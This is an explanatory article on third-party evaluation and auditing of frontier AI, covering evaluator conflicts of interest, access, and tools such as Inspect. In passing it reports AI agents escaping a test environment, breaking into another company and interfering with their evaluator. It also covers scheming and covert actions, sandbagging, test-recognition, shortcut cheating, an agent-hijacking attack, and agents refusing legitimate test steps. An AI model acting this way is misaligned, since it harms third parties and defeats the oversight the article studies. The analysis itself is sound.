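# Independent evaluation of frontier AI for regulators, and conflicts of interest in auditing AI developers

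## Who evaluates frontier AI, and why it became a public question

In independent evaluation of frontier AI, outside organisations test the most capable AI systems and check what the companies building them claim about safety. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the autumn of 2026. The companies that train these models, called developers, run most of the safety tests themselves, and for years few people outside the field paid much attention to who else tested the models. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into another company's systems. By the end of September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, and six technology firms had signed a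 White House document in which they promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators.

### Tests, audits and the documents around them

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards hold. Testers typically give the system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. If a model is very good at hacking or biology, its developer may make the public version refuse certain requests. If it lies, or does things nobody asked it to do, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

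In red teaming, testers act as attackers and look for ways to make a system fail. At a workshop in October 2024, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described attacks he had worked on, including some that make a model divulge personal information from its training data and others that steal parts of a working model. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) recounts the workshop.

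An auditor checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. Suppose a developer has promised that its model will refuse nearly all requests for help with a biological weapon. An evaluation can show how often the model refused in one set of tests. An auditor has to decide whether the developer kept its promise, which also depends on whether the tests were sound and whether the developer tested the version it sells.

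Two kinds of document come up constantly in this work. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. It usually includes some evaluation results, though NPR found that developers can give scant detail on how they reached them. A developer safety framework is a company's own set of rules about which safeguards it must add as its models grow more capable. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarises as tying additional safeguards to specified thresholds of capability and risk. A framework gives an auditor something definite to check a company against, but it is a weaker standard than a law because the company wrote it and can change it.

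It is uncertain how well any test predicts a model's behaviour in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to generalise results beyond the settings tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models now recognise test conditions so readily that researchers are losing the ability to see how models behave when they believe they are unobserved. Mallen does not think this makes the findings worthless. He sees fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat at a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal. If a model can tell a test from real work, records of its real work become important evidence, and the developer holds much of it.

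### The developer, the evaluator and the relying party

Any audit involves three roles: the developer, the evaluator who examines it, and the relying party, who acts on the evaluator's conclusion. A relying party might be a regulator deciding whether to intervene, an insurer setting a premium, a hospital choosing a model, or a member of the public. Relying parties need somebody else's conclusion because they usually lack the expertise to inspect the evidence themselves or cannot see it because the developer keeps it confidential.

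Product safety checks are classified by who performs them. A manufacturer that tests its own electric kettle performs a first-party check. A supermarket chain that tests a sample because it plans to stock the kettle performs a second-party check, since it is a customer with its own interest in the deal. A laboratory that neither makes nor buys kettles performs a third-party check when it tests this one against a published safety standard. In AI, OpenAI's tests of an OpenAI model are first-party, a bank's trial of the model before purchase is second-party, and a test by an unconnected nonprofit is third-party.

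Some arrangements don't fit these names well. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models, an exercise that OpenAI described as the first of its kind. Each tester was an outsider but also a direct competitor of the company it tested.

A "third-party" tester may still be hired by the company whose product it tests. Kettle makers, for example, commonly pay the laboratory that tests their kettles. In frontier AI, evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, has pointed to this as a possible conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The public relies on the results but has no part in negotiating these contracts.

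### The organisations

Andrew Freedman told NPR that he estimates the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes legislation on outside checks.

The most prominent of these evaluators is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own and increasingly reviews developers' own risk assessments. It takes no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research* page, although developers give it model access and tokens, the units in which they meter model use.

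Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which a model appears to follow its developers' intentions while pursuing some other aim. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes test environments that OpenAI and Apollo built together. They found "covert actions", defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task, in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. After OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about a written anti-scheming rule before acting, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases, although OpenAI cautioned that part of the drop might be due to the model getting better at recognising tests. Apollo helped to repair the models as well as test them, which is common in this field and makes Apollo's work harder to classify.

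Several other nonprofits have a narrower focus. SecureBio tests the biological capabilities of models. Redwood Research studies the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Transluce researches ways to examine AI systems, and OpenAI has engaged it to look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on standards for such checks. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation in its AEF-1 standard. Commercial firms have also entered the field, including the consultancy Accenture and Vals AI, a start-up that grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 (CNBC, 2026).

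Governments have their own testers. Britain founded what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described it as a place where researchers could look for dangers without the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, leads the evaluation of early models that Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to share before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which places legal duties on developers.

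### From voluntary tests to a White House accord

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022. She thought a neutral outside body should be developing evaluations, and she expected to be a more effective critic from outside. Her new project, ARC Evals, began within the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, and became a separate organisation, METR, in December 2023, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. It tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. These tests were voluntary, and Barnes had doubts about how far they could be relied on. Lawmakers and executives were converging on a plan to test models for danger, but she told TIME in 2024 that the plan might depend on tests that did not yet exist.

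At the October 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who led the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves." Outside evaluations became more thorough after that. METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) called its assessment of GPT-5 before release a "big step forward" in judging whether a new model could cause a catastrophic loss of control. In October 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and in March 2026 it red-teamed the systems Anthropic uses to monitor agents internally. In these two reviews METR examined whether a developer's own reasoning and controls were sound, which is much closer to an audit than the earlier tests of whether a finished model could do something dangerous.

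When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the spring, government testers at AISI had not been able to run the tests needed to verify the final configuration of the model's safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe, and added that developers have no obligation to heed an evaluator.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI later disclosed that the agents were its own. OpenAI also brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate, and METR said it took no payment, CNBC reported. METR published the resulting report on 26 August. Anthropic's chief executive later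 said, according to Outlook India, that the agents had attacked systems outside their instructions and had tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

The damage was small, but the timing revealed a weakness in the existing system of evaluation, because the agents did this during a test inside the company. An outside evaluator who gets a finished model shortly before launch comes too late to prevent such an incident and would ordinarily never hear of it. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

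On 12 September, three days after a former Anthropic researcher publicly accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. The breach was one of his two reasons for this change of course. He wrote that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. The first step of his plan, and the only one that Anthropic took on alone, was for each developer to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. These evaluators would verify that the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. Amodei's reason was that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims (The Indian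 Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this a great idea the same day and promised that "we will do the same" (The Guardian, *We must slow the pace*).

AI evaluators were now getting attention they were hardly used to. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, and California's governor signed Bauer-Kahan's two bills, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good and has long counted advanced AI among the gravest risks.

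On 29 September President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended and did not, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* noted. The single page commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use;
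- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same thing from outside;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, though the signatories acknowledged that its measures might become law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that they did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Amodei's and Altman's promises two weeks earlier were more demanding in one important respect, because both men had specified the access evaluators would get. A company could hire an outside firm for a brief, narrow review and still claim to have honoured the accord.

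Both developers have since given evaluators access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, but many researchers judged the terms well short of Altman's promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

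### The problem of access

Outsiders cannot check a developer without inside access, and the developer controls that access. Some of the secrecy is justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Somebody therefore has to see the evidence on the public's behalf, and the most important evidence is inside the company. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes methods for analysing a developer's internal incidents, finding out whether training hid signs of worse behaviour, and judging whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected. An evaluator can do little of this with the public version of a model, so it has to negotiate for access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told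 NPR that in these negotiations the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the developers employ thousands. An evaluator that publishes a damaging report about one model will also need the same company's consent to examine the next.

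## Evaluating for a regulator and advising a developer

An evaluator that finds a fault in a model can tell the developer, which may fix it, or someone outside the company, who then decides what to do about the developer. One test can serve both purposes. But much of an evaluator's work is advisory, meaning the evaluator does it for the developer's use and owes nothing to anyone else. Outsiders have far less reason to rely on advisory work.

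House sales offer a familiar comparison. An owner preparing to sell may pay a builder to inspect the house and list what needs repair. The buyer's surveyor later inspects the same roof. The builder may be honest and know more about roofs than the surveyor, but he looked only where the owner asked, the owner keeps his list, and the buyer has no claim against him if the roof leaks.

### Five questions about any test

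It helps to ask who commissions the work, who sets the questions, who the evaluator owes a duty to, who receives the full result, and what happens after a bad result. A duty here means an obligation that a particular party can hold the evaluator to. The table gives typical answers for four kinds of work.

| | Contracted red-team exercise | Voluntary pre-release test | Statutory audit | Test by a government institute |
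|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who commissions it?** | The developer | The developer, by inviting an evaluator | A law requires it, though the developer may still choose and pay the auditor | The government, usually with the developer's consent |
| **Who sets the questions?** | Mostly the developer, which picks the safeguards to attack | The evaluator, within the access and time the developer allows | The law or a published standard; the auditor picks the methods | The institute, within the access it has agreed with the developer |
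| **To whom does the evaluator owe its duty?** | The developer | The developer, by contract; the public only through the evaluator's own mission | The regulator and anyone else the law names | Its government |
| **Who receives the full result?** | The developer | The evaluator and the developer | The developer's board and executives, and in some cases the regulator | The institute and, for faults it wants fixed, the developer |
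| **What follows from a bad result?** | The developer decides whether to fix the fault | The developer decides; the evaluator may publish if its contract allows | The developer must respond, and the regulator can act if the law gives it powers | The developer decides, unless a law gives the government more power |

Laws on audits differ, so the statutory column follows the design proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). In that design, the auditor sets its own criteria instead of validating tests the company has picked. The company may correct factual errors but may not influence the conclusions, and the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The developer can pay for such an audit while the auditor owes its duty to someone else, so it isn't enough to ask who hired the evaluator.

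Red teaming is the easiest case. According to OpenAI's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to snapshots of GPT-4o over several months before its launch in 2024. OpenAI says it uses red teaming to stress-test particular safeguards and to collect data for building further evaluations. An outsider who hears about the exercise learns that many people attacked the model, but learns little about which attacks still work.

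Voluntary pre-release testing is harder to classify, because the evaluator can be independent in its methods but bound to the developer in almost everything else. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. The contracts call the evaluator the "Supplier" and class its findings as OpenAI's confidential information. The evaluator may use that information only to perform services for OpenAI or in research publications that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy and never makes payment depend on the result. In June 2026 METR (2026) published what it called an independent external evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR had real independence in choosing its own tests, but a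 regulator would still want to know whether the approval requirement changed what it wrote.

Outsiders often fail to distinguish these cases. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, asked them in 2025 whether they had commissioned outside tests before release, and its form gave Britain's AISI as an example answer. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes alongside METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. All of them had tested OpenAI's models, but the government institutes answered to their governments rather than to OpenAI.

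### Judging your own advice

Suppose a developer asks an evaluator to help write its safety framework. The evaluator suggests that the company tighten security once a model can do a week of a skilled programmer's work unaided, and the company adopts the rule. A year later a regulator asks the same evaluator whether the framework is adequate. If a week was the wrong threshold, the evaluator must report its own mistake. If the evaluator overlooked a danger when helping with the draft, it will probably do so again, since it brings the same assumptions to the review.

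Accountants call this a self-review threat. It can arise without bad faith, even if the evaluator gave its advice for free. The threat is smaller when the regulator asks only whether the developer followed its framework, because the evaluator can then compare the company's conduct with a written text, which it may know better than anyone.

METR's history comes fairly close to this example. *About METR* says that METR prototyped an approach in which developers scale up safeguards as they measure greater capabilities, and *Careers* says that most major AI developers have now adopted such policies. METR also reviews the risk assessments of companies that use them. But proposing a general approach is very different from writing one company's thresholds, and METR can criticise a developer's report on sabotage without having to defend the approach. Its position would be more awkward if a regulator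 asked whether capability thresholds are a sound basis for safety policy at all.

A clearer example of advisory work came in 2025, when OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anybody can download. OpenAI wanted to estimate how dangerous the models could become if a malicious user trained them further. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers, including METR, to review its methods instead. They spent several weeks on the test records and sent recommendations. In response, OpenAI changed its procedure, recorded which suggestions it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. METR published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up in October 2025.

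This advice was useful. However, if METR later audited OpenAI's method for estimating worst-case risk, it would be examining a procedure it had helped to shape. Because the recommendations are public, readers could at least see which parts METR had influenced.

Apollo may face the question sooner. It worked with OpenAI in 2025 on tests for covert behaviour, and its current assignment there is to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. If OpenAI's case rests partly on that joint work, Apollo will be judging its own contribution.

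### What evaluators say they will not do

In *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an early statement of its aims, Apollo Research expected outside auditors both to inform policymakers about dangerous capabilities and to advise developers on how to build agents with protective guardrails. It argued that auditors and developers might write better safety standards together than either could alone, partly because an outside auditor sees inside several companies. It also warned that audits could create false confidence or serve as "safety washing", which makes a company look safer than it is, and thought that an auditor's recommendations needed a regulator's authority behind them. Apollo still does both kinds of advising. According to Lawfare's biography of Matteo Pistillo, a senior researcher at the firm, he gives governance advice to decision-makers in government and in frontier AI companies.

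METR was more reluctant to call itself an auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, and said METR did not yet have the formal arrangements and access commitments it thought third-party evaluators should have.

Both organisations have since published limits on what they accept. METR takes no payment from developers and says it cannot accept donations that their employees make or direct. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports. It earns a small part of its income from advising a regulator, the European AI Office, under a technical assistance contract.

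Apollo takes the opposite view of payment and generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) it gives four rules from its internal policy:

- It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome.
- It refuses grants or investments, outside its evaluation contracts, from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
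- It takes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation off that organisation's evaluation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

None of these four rules deals with self-review. An Apollo employee with no financial interest in a developer could help design a safeguard one year and judge it the next without breaking any of them.

*We are committed to transparency*, by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that consults for developers, comes a little closer. FAR.AI caps revenue from for-profit developers at 10% of its total and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish insights from its work. It also leaves decisions about implementation to the client, so it has less to defend later, though it still has to defend its recommendations. FAR.AI concedes that confidentiality agreements often stop it from commenting publicly on tests of unreleased models.

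These rules mostly guard against evaluators who want to please a client, and do much less about evaluators who sincerely believe their own earlier advice. A simple additional rule would require evaluators to list, in every audit, the advice they have given on the matter under review, and to decline the audit if that advice was substantial. Small organisations would find this rule hard to follow, because few people have the expertise and many of them have already advised someone.

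### Goodfire at OpenAI

OpenAI calls Goodfire's work an "embedded assessment", as it does the work of the other three organisations it signed in November. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, and says on its company page that its goal is AI that people can understand, debug and shape like software. Its researchers will use Goodfire's platform inside OpenAI to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. According to ITPro, OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience", although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

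This counts as advisory work under the five questions. OpenAI commissions it, and the subject is OpenAI's own training runs. The findings go first to the people who train the models, who change the training if a result is bad. No published term gives Goodfire a duty to a regulator or any other outside party. By contrast, Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR, except in a few restricted categories, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

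Critics took a similar view of Goodfire. The newsletter thezvi said the engagement looked a lot like contract work, but welcomed the extra help with interpretability. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, since "deep access" could mean almost anything. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI responded to criticism of the whole programme by saying that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is a reasonable answer about the depth of access, but it doesn't explain why work intended mainly for OpenAI's researchers should have the same name as work intended mainly to produce a public report.

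OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire, according to a report in The Information citing people familiar with the talks. The details here come from a summary of that report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was investigating incidents involving its models, it approached Goodfire several times, and Altman took part in the discussions. One executive suggested a price above $5 billion, or some other commercial arrangement. Goodfire had been valued at $1.25 billion in February. They reached no deal, reportedly because Goodfire's managers expected to do better in the long run by staying independent and selling to several developers. Anthropic had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

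If the report is right, OpenAI wanted Goodfire's technology for its own use before it called the firm an independent assessor. The failed sale isn't evidence that Goodfire will bias its findings, and one could read the refusal as a sign that it values its independence. But a company that hopes to sell tools to developers has commercial reasons to keep them happy. That is ordinary for an adviser, and OpenAI may get very good advice. It becomes a problem when people outside OpenAI treat Goodfire's presence as a check on the company. OpenAI has invited them to do so by saying that the embedded assessments support its commitments under the White House accord.

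### Government institutes that help to fix models

Goodfire's work is easy to classify once one ignores the label. Government institutes are harder, because they really do both jobs.

In July 2025 CAISI, the American institute, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two new security flaws and at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions take over the AI system. The combined attack succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A successful attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI patched the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them,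 according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

AISI worked with OpenAI over a longer period on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of models with some protections removed, and the two organisations met weekly. AISI sent more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with engineering changes, stricter enforcement of its policies and some retraining of models.

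There is no good reason to object to any of this. If CAISI had held its discovery back for a report to officials, users would have stayed exposed in the meantime. The institutes are also better placed than a hired consultant to do both jobs, because they belong to governments and the developer is not their client. They can use what they learn while fixing a product to give ministers better-informed advice.

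An institute that has spent months strengthening a safeguard is poorly placed to tell its government that the safeguard is inadequate. OpenAI describes both partnerships as voluntary, so an institute might also lose its access to the next model if it publishes a harsh judgement. And an adviser can stop wherever its client chooses, which doesn't help someone who needs a verdict. AISI did not check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. That would be a minor omission in a joint engineering project, but it meant that a minister who wanted to know whether the released product was safe had no answer from AISI.

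An institute could partly address the problem by reporting faults to the developer as it finds them and having different staff write a separate conclusion for the government about the version the developer releases. That would need more people and some agreement on how long the developer must wait.

### Help with safety work, or verification for outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for companies that build frontier models, gave the fullest statement of the developers' side of this argument in an August 2025 report. The report describes three possible functions of outside assessment. In confirmation, an outsider checks whether the developer ran its tests properly and drew conclusions that the evidence supports. In robustness work, the outsider examines the same safety claims with its own methods, or attacks the safeguards as a criminal would. In supplementation, the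 outsider fills gaps in the developer's expertise or staffing. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test that nobody at the company could.

The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessment can complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but does not replace them. Internal teams know their own systems best. Reviewers of a test's design are most useful early, while the developer can still change it, and reviewers of a whole safety argument do better when they can discuss it repeatedly with the people who wrote it. The Forum also says that few organisations are qualified, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare.

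These are good arguments for close collaboration, and the CAISI and gpt-oss cases both support them, but they are weaker as arguments about independence. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in an assessor and how deep the assessment should go. Open-ended testing can even involve the developer's own employees, if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. The Forum focuses mostly on whether the tester brings a fresh method and says less about whom the tester answers to, partly because its report leaves out broader auditing practices and regulatory compliance.

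Brundage and colleagues start from two problems. The parties who rely on an assessment cannot see inside the company, and the developer has a commercial interest in a favourable conclusion. A developer's safety team can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule, and an outside adviser who reports only to the same managers does little to relieve that pressure. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors verify developers' claims, with deep access, disclosed financial ties and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

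The two positions overlap. Brundage and colleagues also say that auditing complements internal safety work, and they cite faults that AISI and CAISI found, and developers then fixed, as evidence that outside assessment is worthwhile. They want auditors to pass good practices from one developer to another, which is a kind of advice. They also accept that an audit needs a meaningful standard, and the Forum is right that the field mostly lacks one. Both sides have a stake in the question. The Forum represents the companies being examined, and the paper's co-authors include employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could expect more work if audits became common.

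They disagree about whether an outsider may rely on the result, and Brundage and colleagues have the better argument. A developer that wants help can arrange the work as it likes. But once the developer offers that work to others as a reason to trust it, they need to know what the evaluator examined, what the evaluator was free to report and who the evaluator answered to.

If people mistake advice for verification, the developer gets credit for a check that nobody made on the public's behalf. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing". A company can earn such credit by hiring many testers, even if they all report only to the company. A regulator that mistakes advice for verification may decide it doesn't need to commission its own test.

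A developer that treats an audit as advice will see its findings as suggestions. OpenAI acted as a client should when it declined some of the outside recommendations on gpt-oss and explained why, but a developer that declines an auditor's finding has still failed on that point. If engineers suspect that everything they tell an adviser will reach a regulator, they will show the adviser less, and the developer will learn of some faults only after release.

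## Testing tools that regulators and outside evaluators can run themselves

A regulator that doubts a developer's account of a model can run some of its own tests. Most of the testing software is free, and government institutes wrote much of it. Starting a test is now fairly easy, but it is much harder to keep the test questions from the developer and to judge how much a good result proves.

### How an evaluation runs

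The evaluator decides what to measure and writes or borrows a set of tasks. It then connects the model to an evaluation harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools, records what it does and scores the result. The evaluator also tries to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation, for example by rewording the instructions, adding tools or allowing more attempts. After the run, it reads some of the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did, to check that the scores are valid. The report should give the model version and settings along with the score, since a reader can't interpret the score without them.

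Inspect, a free harness that Britain's AISI released in 2024, handles most of this work. Every Inspect evaluation has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is usually a table with questions in one column and correct answers or grading guidance in another. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer from the model, and the scorer judges that answer.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation illustrates this with the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to see whether someone understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In one story, Hannah and Noah are on a patio, where a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model is asked where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the correct answer is the pantry because she moved it there herself. A model that treats every such story as a trick might answer "the bucket".

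The dataset here supplies the story, the question and the target word "pantry". The solver asks the model to reason step by step, collects an answer, and then has the model criticise and improve that answer. Because the model may reply with a whole paragraph, the scorer uses a language model to decide whether it agrees with the target. An evaluator can measure how much the self-criticism helps by deleting that stage and running the test again.

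The same few lines of code work on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other companies, or on a model that runs on the evaluator's own machines. The UK AI Security Institute offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations with the software. A test of hacking ability has the same three parts as the sweater example, but the solver may let the model work on a computer for hours, inside a sandbox that isolates its code from other systems.

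Longer tests involve many small decisions that can change the score. One example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model may run Python code, but each run stops after 30 seconds. Once the model has used 660,000 tokens, it must submit an answer in its next message, and the conversation ends at a million tokens. A slow but capable model might do better with a higher limit.

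Elicitation gets harder if a model may be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that further training reliably restored the abilities of sandbagging models, even with a single correct demonstration of the task, while better prompts did not. However, the same training sometimes raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

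### Reading the transcripts

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) show in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* why an evaluator should read the logs as well as the score. They used Inspect to run Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, ten times, for a total of 400 runs. The results were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the weak runs, they found that the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had given up halfway.

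The model scored low on hacking partly because it sometimes refused to help, but someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that it was bad at hacking. A regulator needs to distinguish refusal from inability, because an attacker who gets round the refusals would have a more capable tool than its score indicated.

The team then tried to count the refusals by searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". The search missed many, since models refuse in varied language. The team therefore used a language model, which could judge meaning, as a scanner (an automatic method for finding patterns in transcripts). Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to read transcripts themselves first and to check the scanner's results against human judgement. They also suggest examining successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, because the model may have found a shortcut the test's designers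 didn't intend. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, has concluded that cheating of this kind is already a challenge for evaluators and may get worse as models become more capable.

AISI and its partner Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, the free tool used in that work. *Transect* (2026) presents a newer tool, built on Inspect Scout, that turns a very long run into an account of what the agent did and links each finding to the part of the transcript that supports it.

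Transluce's Docent does a similar job across whole collections of runs. An evaluator might ask it where and why a new version of a model did worse than the old one. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent* documentation, the resulting report cites the runs behind every claim. This matters when one language model summarises the behaviour of another, because a person can open the cited run and check. Transluce says that more than 25 organisations have used Docent, including METR, Apollo, Redwood Research and government evaluators. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also used it. Transluce gets most of its money from donors, and was earning about 20% of its funding when it made an undated appeal for $11 million.

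### What governments use

CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the American institute helped shape Inspect Scout around its own needs and contributed to the guide by Dubois and colleagues. The British and American institutes therefore share methods and, to some extent, software. METR also had a co-author on the guide.

The EU AI Office buys outside expertise from Transluce and METR. Its choice of contractors probably matters more than its choice of software, because the hard judgements come before and after the software runs.

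Some public tools are based on a law or a list of principles. COMPL-AI, which ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released in 2024, translates broad requirements of the EU's AI Act into existing technical tests. Regulators can run these tests on a model, but a good score is not a legal finding that the model complies. Singapore's government developed AI Verify, a framework and software toolkit that companies can use to check their own systems against principles such as fairness and transparency. Project Moonshot extends this work to language models and combines standard tests with red teaming. These tools are better suited to a bank checking a customer chatbot than to an institute testing whether a frontier model can attack a network.

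NIST has tested a method that gives more weight to how people use a product. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The scenarios were mundane, including a meal planner and a system that had to avoid television spoilers. The pilot combined model tests and red teaming with trials of the applications in use, which can reveal problems that a fixed list of questions misses.

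Shared tools save small organisations a lot of work and make results easier to compare, but they also spread mistakes. If a popular test contains a faulty answer key, every institute that uses it will get the same wrong result, and their agreement may look like confirmation. As one precaution, Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that maintains a public collection of tests for Inspect, now accepts code only from approved contributors and asks everyone else to report faults with the logs that demonstrate them, according to its *inspect-evals 0.22.0* page.

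### Keeping the questions secret

A model that has seen a test's questions during training may score well from memory. This can happen without the developer intending it, because published tests end up in the enormous amounts of text used for training. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of leakage in roughly half of 31 models. It also cites work in which score inflation grew with the amount of leaked material and the size of the model.

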